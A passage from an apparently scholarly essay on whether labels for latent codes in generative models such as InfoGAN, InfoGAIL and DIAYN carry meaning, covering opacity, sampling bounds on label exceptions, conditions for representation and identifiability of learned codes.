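Someone might still object that people cannot know even what a value does if they don't understand the generator. The argument would run as follows:

1. What an input means lies in its effect on the output.
2. To know that effect in every context, one must know the mapping from inputs to outputs.
3. Nobody knows the mapping, because the generator is opaque.
4. Therefore, nobody knows what the input means.

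A context is everything that affects the output except the code. For an image, that is the noise input and any other codes. For a driving policy, it includes the road, the other cars and the randomness in the car's actions. The argument has a gap because its first premise is about an effect, while the second is about the effect *in every context*. The conclusion follows only if knowing what an input means requires knowing what it does in every context.

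The premise that a code value's meaning lies in its effects is plausible as a minimum requirement. No convention gives a code value a meaning before training, as one does for a word like "seven", so people can only use its effect on outputs to choose a label. If two values had the same effect in every context, nobody could have a reason to label them differently. But a regular effect may not be enough, since people might have no concept for it.

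Effects depend on context in transparent models too. In Lipton's example of a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Anyone can read that weight, but it is easy to misinterpret without knowing which other features the model includes.

**Does knowing the effect require knowing the mapping?** If "knowing the mapping" means knowing how the generator computes its output, then knowing the effect does not require it. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. To find the factorial of 7, the program can multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 7 one after another, or it can first call itself to find the factorial of 6 and then multiply the result by 7. Someone who knows that the program calculates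 factorials can predict its output without knowing which method it uses.

Drivers are in a similar position. They know that turning the steering wheel left makes the car go left, though many of them could not explain the engine or the steering column. They also don't know what the wheel does in every context. On ice, the car may slide straight on. Drivers still know what a steering wheel is for, because ordinary knowledge of controls covers normal conditions and perhaps a few familiar exceptions.

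One weakness of the comparison is that engineers understand the steering. They designed the linkage to work the same way on roads that nobody has driven yet, and drivers benefit from that knowledge without having it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the digit generator. A closer comparison is a passenger who asks a taxi driver to pass the next car on the left. The passenger can predict the manoeuvre, even though nobody can explain how the driver's brain turns those words into movements of the wheel. But the passenger shares a language with the driver and has a lifetime's experience of other people, whereas nobody has such experience with a newly trained network. So people can know what an input does without knowing the mechanism, but someone has to collect the evidence for any particular code.

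"Knowing the mapping" could also mean knowing which output each input produces. That would be sufficient for labeling a code, but it is more than a label requires. To know that the third value always produces a seven, one needs to know only that each image shows a seven, not the brightness of its 784 pixels. Even so, checking every image is infeasible. If each of the 62 noise inputs and the two continuous codes could take only two settings, high and low, there would still be 2⁶⁴ combinations for each value of the discrete code, or about 18 billion billion. Running them all at a million images per second would take more than 580,000 years. A mathematical proof could cover every combination at once, but it would need an exact definition of "looks like a seven to a person", and there isn't one.

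The premise is therefore partly right, since without an account of how the generator works, nobody can currently establish that a label holds in every context.

**Is the mapping unknown?** Creel quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants to know. Someone who wants to explain how the generator draws a seven lacks nearly all of them. Someone who wants to know what the third value usually produces can run the generator thousands of times, and can also change only the code while holding the noise input fixed, and few objects of scientific study can be tested so easily or with such control.

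A full explanation of large networks is unlikely to arrive soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that his team at the AI company Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a network's mechanisms completely. He says that describing its internal activity in text is proving feasible, but the descriptions are not yet reliable enough to serve as a main defence.

An opaque mapping is therefore a good reason to doubt any claim about what a code does in all contexts, but it doesn't rule out learning what the code does in the contexts where people use it.

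### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan defends a more ambitious thesis. In her view, what mainly limits how much people can understand with the help of a neural network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. The opacity of the model matters much less. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or a harmless mole. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low and the network can contribute to understanding.
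- A second predicts diseases from medical records and was more accurate than competing models. It had unexpected trouble with a common form of diabetes, possibly because doctors test for it routinely. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the development of disease.
- A third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given one gay and one straight person, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

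Sullivan argues that opacity cannot explain why the first network provides more understanding than the third, because all three are equally opaque. The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because a transparent version of each network might have provided more understanding.

For latent codes, Sullivan's distinction separates two questions. The first, whether a code value makes InfoGAIL's policy pass on the left, is about the policy. The second, whether the code corresponds to a difference between human drivers, is about the world, and her thesis applies to this one. The 81.9% agreement with the side the expert passed on is evidence of such a correspondence. Burn-InfoGAIL's score of 0.38 for agreement with the simulated drivers' styles indicates a weaker one. Explaining the networks' weights would not change either number.

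Sullivan concedes that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs, and nothing about its algorithm, have a "quite limited" understanding. Her example is a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which residents of two kinds live on a grid and move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are like them. The neighbourhoods end up segregated. Someone who knew only that mixed grids go in and segregated grids come out would learn nothing about how individual preferences can cause segregation. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than this, because researchers know how they train and test them. But this knowledge applies equally to every value of a code, so it cannot explain why the third value produces a seven and the fourth produces something else.

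Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that understanding is hindered by uncertainty about the causal mechanisms in the world behind the patterns a network has found. Jensen compares such networks to phenomenological models, which describe regularities in data without explaining them. The comparison fits a driving code well. Researchers could use InfoGAIL to establish that drivers overtake on either the left or the right, and still not know why a driver chose one side.

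One can also separate understanding from justified trust. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends "computational reliabilism", the view that the justification for relying on an algorithm can come from outside it, without displaying its internal functions and variables. On a view like this, a good record of outputs matching a label could justify relying on that label, though it would not amount to understanding the generator.

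### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is much less willing to accept partial accounts. She objects to building a second, simpler model to explain a black box. She argues that such an explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it or the model.

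Her more fundamental objection is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while describing a different calculation from the model's own. In her example, a model that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend may use only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the available data. A second model that used race could imitate its predictions fairly accurately, and people would wrongly conclude that the original used race too.

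This objection is weaker against a latent code, because the code is an input to the generator. Anyone can change it, hold everything else fixed and observe the difference. A label can also be incomplete without being wrong. "Seven" leaves out the slant and thickness of the strokes, but it can be true of every image that the code's third value produces.

Her argument about the 10% does apply. In Mukherjee and colleagues' model, the labels failed to match about 3% of generated images. Someone browsing digits can see these exceptions and discard them, but someone in a car discovers an exception only after the car has started to do something that doesn't match the label.

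Rudin proposes calling most accounts of black boxes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". A label for a code is a summary in this sense, because it describes what the outputs for one value of the code have in common but not how the generator produces them.

She also criticises how researchers select their demonstrations. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affected a classifier's answer, and papers often show them only for the correct answer. In her example, the map for why a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as the map for why it shows a flute. Readers who see only the husky map might think it explains something. Similarly, Chen and colleagues illustrate only four of the ten codes for faces, so readers cannot judge whether a clear label is typical of InfoGAN's codes or an exception.

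Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start. To predict reoffending, she presents three rules about age and past crimes that are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that requires more than 130 pieces of information. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for generating faces, and Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision. For driving, however, engineers may not need a learned code. If a rule-based controller like the one behind Kuefler and Kochenderfer's simulated drivers is realistic enough, they can set the gap to the car ahead directly.

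Her argument is about high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and how much a summary is worth depends on the stakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim give "a knob to tweak image lighting" as an example of something usable, and InfoGAN's lighting code for house numbers is such a knob. If it fails, the user sees a badly lit picture and tries again. Sullivan herself later argued, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), that people need more transparency about a model's inferences when errors could do more harm.

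### How far sampling can go

If the evidence for a label consists of outputs, it is possible to calculate how much a given number of them can establish. Suppose someone sets the digit code to its third value, draws 3,000 noise inputs at random and gets a seven every time. Let p be the true rate of exceptions. The probability of finding none in 3,000 independent samples is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.001, this probability is 0.0497, or just under 5%, and it is smaller for higher rates. So if more than 0.1% of images were exceptions, the test would have found at least one more than 95% of the time. This is what it means to say, with 95% confidence, that the exception rate is at most about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of samples gives a good approximation of the bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

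| Random samples, no exceptions | Highest exception rate compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A label can fail a quarter of the time and still fit all ten images in a printed figure. If it fits all 3,000 samples, it is good enough for many purposes, but a million generated images could still include a thousand exceptions. One exception among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

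The calculation covers only one value. If someone tests all ten values with 3,000 samples each, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong can be as high as 40%. Keeping the overall confidence at 95% takes about 5,300 samples per value.

Someone also has to judge whether each output fits the label. If the judge notices only half of the exceptions, the true bound is 0.2% rather than 0.1%. The classifier that Mukherjee and colleagues used has an error rate of 0.8% on real digits, so it could not establish a bound of 0.1% without human help.

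The samples must also be independent. Successive frames of a run resemble each other, and the code stays fixed throughout. If 3,000 frames come from 30 runs, there are only 30 independent tests of whether the car passes on the left, and the bound is 9.5%.

Above all, the bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Image generators are a favourable case because the designers specify the distribution of the noise input, and users can draw from the same one. The bound no longer applies if users search for unusual inputs. Lipton mentions image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images but fail after a change too small for a person to see. A deliberate search finds failures of this kind, which random sampling can miss almost indefinitely.

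No designer controls the distribution of contexts a driving policy will meet. Three thousand flawless runs on one track with one other car don't bound how the policy will behave on a motorway in the rain. Samples taken at [1, 0] and [0, 1] also don't bound its behavior at a code outside the training set, such as InfoGAIL's [0.5, 0.5]. Doshi-Velez and Kim say complex systems are "almost never completely testable", since nobody can list every scenario in which they might fail.

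Using a model can change the distribution. Lipton describes a model that assigned a lower risk of death from pneumonia to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it and the pattern would have disappeared. A driving policy could face a similar problem if other drivers reacted differently to it than to the human it imitates.

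Knowing the mechanism helps here because it can cover contexts that nobody has sampled. COMPAS, for example, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this, and points out that they could see it directly in a transparent model. Someone who had only the outputs would have to think of varying the seriousness of the crime to discover it.

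### Claims that survive

Researchers can support a modest claim about a code even if the generator is opaque to them. The claim is that when they set the code to a given value and draw the other inputs from a stated distribution, the outputs fit a given label, with exceptions no more frequent than a stated rate. They need only enough random samples and a reliable judge. Most published labels come without the distribution and the rate, although both are easy to obtain for images.

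Opacity also doesn't rule out a stronger claim, that people who know the label can predict what the generator will do in situations they haven't seen, and can choose a value to get the result they want. A high score from a recognition network doesn't establish this claim. Establishing it requires participants to predict the output before they see it, in situations drawn from the whole range the claim covers. Sullivan's discussion of a melanoma network is a useful example of how to state such a range. The network's developers trained it mainly on white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin tones, and she limits the understanding it provides to the population it fits.

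A claim that the code captures a real difference between drivers needs further evidence from the drivers. No number of successful runs can support the claim that a value will *always* make the car pass on the left, on any road and in any traffic. Supporting it would require an account of how the policy turns the code into steering, which nobody has.

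## Why carrying information is not the same as having a meaning

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses these examples to introduce a long tradition that explains representation in terms of information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) say that a person's heart rate also carries information about excitement, and green leaves about past sunlight. A latent code carries information in the same sense if a person or a network can work out from the output which value produced it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually expect more than this of a representation.

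The information term in InfoGAN and InfoGAIL rewards a code only for being recoverable from the output. A code can therefore get the highest possible score without corresponding to anything a person would notice or name.

### Three conditions for representing a property

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when something inside a language model represents a property of a sentence. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this suggestion, the researcher needs to know what it would be for the model's internal numbers to represent a word as a verb, and to do so incorrectly. Harding proposes three conditions:

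- **Information:** the internal state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Researchers test the first condition by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the property from the internal state. If the probe does well on new sentences, the state and the property must share information, by the same reasoning that gives InfoGAN its lower bound. Researchers test the second condition by removing that information from the state, changing the rest as little as possible, and checking whether the model's output gets worse. The third condition is met if the state can cause the rest of the model to treat a noun as a verb. Such errors usually worsen the model's performance, so they help explain its failures.

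Harding calls the conditions "building blocks" for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. She draws on several philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, who holds that many explanations in cognitive science depend on internal states that correlate with the world, or correspond to it in some other way, and that interact to help perform a task.

The third condition deals with a problem that information alone cannot solve. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in exactly the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its activity carries reliable information about "a face or a face-like outlet", so if only information matters, responding to an outlet is not a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The response does count as a mistake if the area has a function, such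 as identifying other people. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), one influential response to the problem is that evolution or a history of successful use determines what a state represents.

Some researchers omit the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation alone does not explain a system's failures, so a test for representation need not include it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its purposes. But the condition is hard to give up for a labelled code, because a label that no output could contradict would not help anyone choose a value.

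### Applying the conditions to a code

Harding writes about internal states that represent properties of a system's input. A latent code is an input, and the property it would represent belongs to the output, so Harding's conditions need adapting. For the claim that the third value of the digit code means "seven", the information condition requires the digit in the image to depend on the code. The use condition requires someone or something to rely on that dependence for a task. The misrepresentation condition requires a four produced by the third value to count as an error.

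When the bound on mutual information reaches its maximum of 2.30 nats, the recognition network Q can identify the code from almost every image. But the bound doesn't show which property of the image Q relies on, and it measures only what Q can decode, which a person may not be able to. Baker and colleagues compare such cases to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its original contents only for people who have the key. Q receives the correct code with every generated image during training, while a person usually has only a few rows of pictures.

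**Use.** Whether a code meets this condition depends on the task. One of the generator's tasks during training is to produce realistic images. If someone replaced every code with another random draw just before the generator ran, the individual images would change, but the collection would be just as realistic, because the program draws codes at random anyway. So the generator doesn't need the information in the code for this task. Its other task is to make the code recoverable by Q, and the replacement would prevent Q from recovering the original code. But Q has no role when people later use the generator, except in systems such as Burn-InfoGAIL, where Q chooses the code. For interpretability, the relevant use is by a person who picks the third value to get a seven, and no such person takes part in training.

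**Misrepresentation.** In the grid that Chen and colleagues printed, a 7 appears in the column they identify with 9. This is an error under the label "nines", but the information term doesn't penalise it, provided that Q still assigns the image to the value that produced it. Without a label, the value could equally stand for "a nine, or a seven of this kind", which is the disjunction problem again. The information term penalises only Q's wrong guesses about the code. People have to supply any other standard of correctness by choosing a label and relying on it.

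### Ten digits or ten thicknesses

A thought experiment shows that the objective has little to do with digits. Suppose the MNIST images are sorted by stroke thickness and split into ten bands with equal numbers of images, and that two generators each produce the same range of images as MNIST. In the first generator, the code selects the digit and the noise determines everything else, including the thickness. In the second, the code selects the thickness band and the noise determines the digit.

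The adversarial term is the same for both generators because the discriminator receives only images, and the two collections of images are identical. In the first system, Q learns to recognise digits. In the second, it learns to measure strokes. If Q makes no errors, then in both cases

L_I = H(c) + E[log Q(c | x)] = ln 10 + 0 = 2.30 nats

so the two generators have the same total score. Strictly speaking, the thickness code is slightly better. MNIST contains more ones than fives, but the program draws each code value exactly a tenth of the time. A generator that devoted one value to each digit would therefore produce too few ones and too many fives, which a good discriminator could detect. The thickness bands are equally common by construction.

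The objective therefore can't explain why Chen and colleagues' code came to represent digits. The explanation must involve other parts of the experiment, such as the networks' structure, how training adjusts their weights and the choice of ten values. These influences aren't fully reliable, since in Kim and Mnih's reruns some information about the digit ended up in the continuous codes and the noise.

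Anyone can label the values of the first code. With the second code, a person might call the first value "thin" and the last "thick", but strokes in neighbouring bands could differ by a fraction of a pixel. Q can measure that difference, but a person probably wouldn't notice it. A code for any other property that Q can detect and that divides the images into ten equally common groups would get the same score, even if nobody has a word for that property.

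### Skills that only a network can tell apart

Something similar has happened in research on skill discovery, in which a simulated robot learns a range of behaviours without demonstrations and without a reward for any particular task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, introduced a well-known method, DIAYN, that does this with a discrete code. The program draws a code value z at the start of each run and keeps it fixed. A network q guesses the value from the robot's current state s, and at every step the policy receives the reward

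log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that value. This reward is InfoGAIL's information term without an expert to imitate. Eysenbach and colleagues call the policy's behaviour for one value a skill, and they warn that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable" without making them different in a meaningful way.

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) illustrates this difference with a hypothetical four-legged robot that lifts one leg 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another. This would hardly alter its walk, but a network could identify the skill from the height of the leg at a particular moment. The paper also shows a trained policy that made apparently the same clockwise turn for different skills, even though its training included a mutual information reward. These skills are lists of three continuous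 numbers, so the parallel with discrete codes is inexact, and a single figure cannot show how often different skills produce the same behavior.

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the objective allows this. Mutual information depends on how much the states visited under different skills overlap. It reaches its maximum once they no longer overlap, so the policy gains nothing by making the skills more different. According to the paper, skills learned this way often have only minor numerical differences, because neural networks can easily detect them.

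In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) make a related point with a grid of 100 squares and an agent that has four skills. If each skill takes the agent to a different neighbouring square, the square identifies the skill. The mutual information between skill and square is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four equally likely skills, although the agent has visited only four of the 100 squares. Skills that each explored a separate quarter of the grid would also score 1.39 nats. Having more skills isn't necessarily better, because an agent with 100 skills could assign one to each square and memorise the grid.

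When Laskin and colleagues ran DIAYN on simulated walking robots, its skills ended in frozen poses. A person could probably tell some of these poses apart and name them, but the skills are of little use for other tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues had obtained running, hopping and flips. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the simulators. In the original experiments, a run ended when the robot lost its balance, which gave the policy a hint about the intended behaviour. In their tests with a one-legged hopping robot, DIAYN learned diverse skills in a simulator with this rule but not in one where every run had the same length. Some of what made the original skills recognisable may therefore have come from the simulator.

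Unlike DIAYN, InfoGAN and InfoGAIL use a discriminator to penalise outputs that don't resemble the data, so a driving policy could not easily signal its code with a strange wobble of the steering wheel. But it could still signal the code through small differences within the range of human driving. If human drivers differ by half a metre in where they drive within a lane, two code values could produce positions ten centimetres apart that both fall within that range.

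### Remedies and what they assume

DIAYN includes one remedy, a reward for choosing actions as randomly as possible. When a robot moves partly at random, small differences between skills are no longer enough for the network to tell them apart, so the skills have to differ more. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, on grids, the best solution divides the squares evenly among the skills, with each skill spending equal time on all of its squares. In Laskin and colleagues' example, each of the four skills would cover 25 squares. There is no such proof for robots with continuous movements, and the frozen poses suggest that the remedy can fail for them.

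Xie and colleagues add random noise to the input of the network that guesses the skill. Suppose two equally common skills differ only in leg height, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best possible guesser is then correct with probability Φ(d / 2σ), where d is the difference in height and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Difference in leg height | Noise (σ) | Best possible accuracy |
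|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.1 cm | almost 100% |
| 1 cm | 1 cm | 69% |
| 1 cm | 5 cm | 54% |
| 23 cm | 5 cm | 99% |

With 5 cm of noise, the policy has to make the skills differ by about 23 cm before the network can identify them reliably. The policy could also gain a little by repeating a small difference. If the leg stayed 1 cm higher for ten frames, with independent noise in each frame, the network's best possible accuracy would rise from 54% to 62%.

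Adding noise to the images would probably also favour the digit code over the thickness code, because a blurred seven still looks like a seven, while neighbouring thickness bands would become hard to distinguish. The designers have to choose how much noise to add, and the method assumes that larger differences matter more. But a small gap between a gripper and a cup can matter more to people than a large change in the speed of a joint.

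Laskin and colleagues instead reward variety in the robot's movements directly. They tested their method on twelve tasks, where a score of 1 represents expert performance. After brief further training, it averaged 0.77 and DIAYN averaged 0.40, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. These scores measure how well the skills prepare a robot for new tasks, not whether people can recognise them. Each skill is also a list of 64 continuous numbers, so there are far too many possible settings for anyone to label one by one.

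Other methods replace mutual information with a measure that keeps growing as skills move further apart. Designers then have to decide how to measure distance, and that choice largely determines what the robot learns. Rho and colleagues discuss three options:

| Distance between two states | What the policy gains from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | Large changes in any measured quantity | Larger changes matter more |
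| "Controllability-aware" distance | Changes that rarely happen | Changes that are hard to bring about matter more |
| Language distance | Changes that alter a description in words | The descriptions include what people care about |

With ordinary distance, a robot arm tends to wave itself about because this is easier than moving an object. The second measure was a response to this problem. Rho and colleagues developed the third, which they calculate in four steps:

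1. A fixed set of rules translates the state, a list of numbers, into a sentence.
2. A large language model rewrites the sentence as a description, following a user's instructions about what to pay attention to.
3. Another network converts the description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
4. The program compares the lists for two states. The distance is zero if they point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge.

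A user can, for example, tell the language model to describe only the arm's distance from an object until the object moves. Movements that don't change this distance get no reward, so the arm learns to approach the object. In another test with four objects, the arm learned skills that moved only the two edible ones, a banana and a can of meat.

Of these remedies, language distance is most closely tied to what people mean by their words. It also comes closest to satisfying Harding's third condition, since a user can describe a goal, have the system choose a skill for it, and count any other behaviour by the robot as an error. But this meaning comes from people, through the instructions, the translation rules and the text the language model learned from, so the method no longer shows that meaningful skills emerge from an information objective alone. It also replaces a person's judgement with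 a language model's, and only a comparison with people can show how well the two agree.

### Names for the parts of a program

McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticised AI researchers for naming the parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what needs to be proved. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his advice to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that records happiness as a kind of STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge of happiness.

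Code values start with the kind of name McDermott recommended, such as [0, 1] or "the third value". People add labels after looking at outputs, so the labels have some evidence behind them, unlike "UNDERSTAND". But a label can imply more than the evidence supports. If we replace the label "aggressive" with G0034, as McDermott recommended, Kuefler and Kochenderfer's finding about their driving code becomes "with G0034, the car changes lanes more often and travels farther". The word "aggressive" would also make most people expect the car to follow others too closely, which the plots of its path were not designed to show. Similarly, "emotion", the label for a code that made faces look more or less happy, suggests fear and surprise, which Chen and colleagues do not mention.

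The same caution applies to technical terms. A frozen pose is a skill under Eysenbach and colleagues' definition, though few people would ordinarily call it one. The recognition network learns to recognise code values, which it may do without recognising a digit or a style of driving.

### Auditing symbols without human annotation

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) proposes using statistics to study discrete symbols without human annotation. The symbols come from V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video by predicting hidden parts of a clip. Its predictions are internal numbers, not pictures, so nobody can see what it has learned by looking at its output. Liu left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on that assigns each patch of a video to one of eight symbols. The most common symbol among a video's 1,568 patches represents the whole video.

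Liu compared pairs of human activities chosen to differ in one physical respect. Archery and bowling differ in grip, kite-flying and high jumping in the shape of the main object, and marching and archery in rhythm. If the symbols occur in different proportions for the two activities, they carry information about the difference. Nobody has to annotate the symbols, but the method depends on the activity labels that came with the videos.

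In all five activities, most videos received the same symbol, number 5. It was assigned to practically all the archery videos, about 90% of the bowling videos and 70% of the marching videos. Liu reports a mutual information of 0.036 for each of the first two pairs and 0.117 for marching and archery. The paper gives these figures in bits, but calculating them from the published percentages produces the same values only in nats. Distinguishing two equally common activities perfectly would take 0.69 nats, so the symbols provided about 5% of the information needed in the first two comparisons and 17% in the third. Liu interprets the shared symbol as a sign that the model has learned the physics common to all human movement, but concedes that having only eight symbols may be part of the reason.

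The paper reports that all three differences are highly significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. But there were at most ten videos of each activity, and the difference between archery and bowling is a single video. The published p-value for that pair, 1.19 × 10⁻⁴, is exactly what a standard chi-squared test returns if each of 20 videos is counted 16 times. If each is counted once, Fisher's exact test, designed for small samples, gives a p-value of 1 for archery and bowling, and 0.21 for marching and archery, where three videos differed. Liu acknowledges that the tests treat parts of the same video as independent, and that the real sample size is closer to the number of videos. On these data, the symbols may carry no information about the activities.

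A larger study could settle that question. Liu suggests shuffling the activity labels many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. If whole videos were shuffled and the real difference still stood out, the symbols would meet Harding's first condition. But the result would not identify the property involved. The archery videos were shot outdoors and the bowling videos indoors, so a symbol that separated them perfectly might reflect the grip, the background or the lighting. Liu says such tests "do not establish what the symbols mean", and leaves this to later work with videos in which only one physical property changes.

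The other two conditions would also remain open. V-JEPA 2 doesn't receive the symbols, so it can't use them, and nothing in the experiment makes it wrong to assign symbol 5 to a bowling video. The statistics could still be useful for monitoring. If the proportions of the symbols changed after an update to the model, engineers would know that something inside it had changed, even if they couldn't say what. To find out what a symbol stands for, they would have to compare many videos that share it, because there is no generator in which they could select symbol 4 and look at the result, as people can with a latent code.

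## Whether the data determine which code is learned

A label describes what a code does in one trained generator. If someone trains the generator again on the same data, the code might come to stand for something else. Statisticians study this problem as a question of identifiability. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, define the term by writing π(θ) for the distribution of outputs that a model produces with parameters θ. The model is identifiable if

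π(θ) = π(θ′) implies θ = θ′

so that no two settings of the parameters produce the same data. This is usually too strict, and researchers settle for showing that θ and θ′ are equivalent in some stated sense. For a discrete code, two versions are equivalent if they differ only in the numbering of the values. The code is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine everything else about it.

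### An impossibility theorem

The best-known result is that the data do not determine which code is learned. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for images that depend on two or more independent factors z₁, z₂ and so on, such as the slant and width of a digit. They showed that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every factor. A generator can take f(z) as its input, convert it back to z and then draw the image. It produces the same images, equally often, as a generator that takes z directly, but changing one of its inputs changes both slant and width.

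The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard bell curve. The factors now form a round cloud of points.
3. Rotate or reflect the cloud so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. A round cloud has the same distribution after any rotation.
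4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution.

If slant s and width w already follow standard bell curves, the third step is enough. The new inputs could be (s + w)/√2 and (s − w)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same curves.

A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two generators, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. More images don't help because the two distributions are identical, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. But the theorem covers arbitrary generators, and real data and networks have structure that may favour one solution. Researchers call such built-in preferences inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled codes without labels requires these biases, and that papers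 should state them.

The theorem assumes that the factors have a density, meaning that their probability is spread over a range and not concentrated on single values. InfoGAN's continuous codes for slant and width satisfy this assumption, but discrete codes don't, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. A one-hot code also stops being one-hot if it is rotated by a few degrees. However, a small example shows that discrete codes have the same problem.

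### Two bits

Suppose a collection contains red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles in equal proportions. One generator has two binary codes, a for shape and b for colour, drawn as independent fair coin flips. A second generator has the codes u = a and v = a XOR b, where XOR gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Image | a (shape) | b (colour) | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
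| Red square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The codes u and v are also independent and fair, since each of their four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. Both generators produce the same images in the same proportions. With either generator, both codes can be recovered exactly from the image, so the mutual information is at its maximum of two bits (1.39 nats). Neither the adversarial term nor the information term in InfoGAN's objective favours one generator over the other.

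The two codes behave differently under an intervention. Starting from a red square, changing a produces a red circle. Changing u while holding v fixed changes both shape and colour, producing a blue circle.

A printed grid would not reveal this. Every image is a square when u is 0 and a circle when u is 1, and in both cases half the images are red and half are blue. People would label u "shape", and the label would fit every image, but changing u alone would also change an object's colour. Changing v alone changes only the colour, but neither value of v corresponds to a single colour, since v = 0 produces red squares and blue circles.

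There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations of two bits to the four images. In eight of them, one bit controls shape and the other controls colour, while the other 16 mix the two. Chen and colleagues used ten ten-valued codes for faces. Any reshuffling of the ten billion combinations of these codes preserves their distribution, and almost all reshufflings mix the codes.

The worst case is when both bits are uniform. *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (2010) proves a general result about such sums, which for XOR, the simplest case, means that a XOR b is independent of a only if b is uniform. If 70% of the objects were red, v would be 0 for 70% of squares but only 30% of circles, so a program that drew u and v independently would produce the wrong proportions. To rule out all mixing of the two bits in this way, both shape and colour have to be unevenly distributed, and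 the designers have to draw the codes with matching probabilities. InfoGAN instead draws all its discrete codes uniformly, which allows the most mixing.

### Renaming, mixing and regrouping

The numbering of the values is also arbitrary, as it was for Li and colleagues' three circles. A code with ten values has 10! = 3,628,800 possible numberings, and training may produce any of them. This is harmless if people relabel the values after each training run. If engineers retrained a driving policy and kept the old labels, "left" and "right" could be swapped.

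Mixing is harmful because it prevents a person from changing one property at a time. Mixing requires at least two codes, or one code and a noise input that also carries information about the property.

A single discrete code can still divide the data into the wrong groups, for instance by stroke thickness instead of digit. Renaming the values does not fix this, because no value corresponds to a digit. The grouping depends partly on how often the program draws each value.

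### Unequal categories

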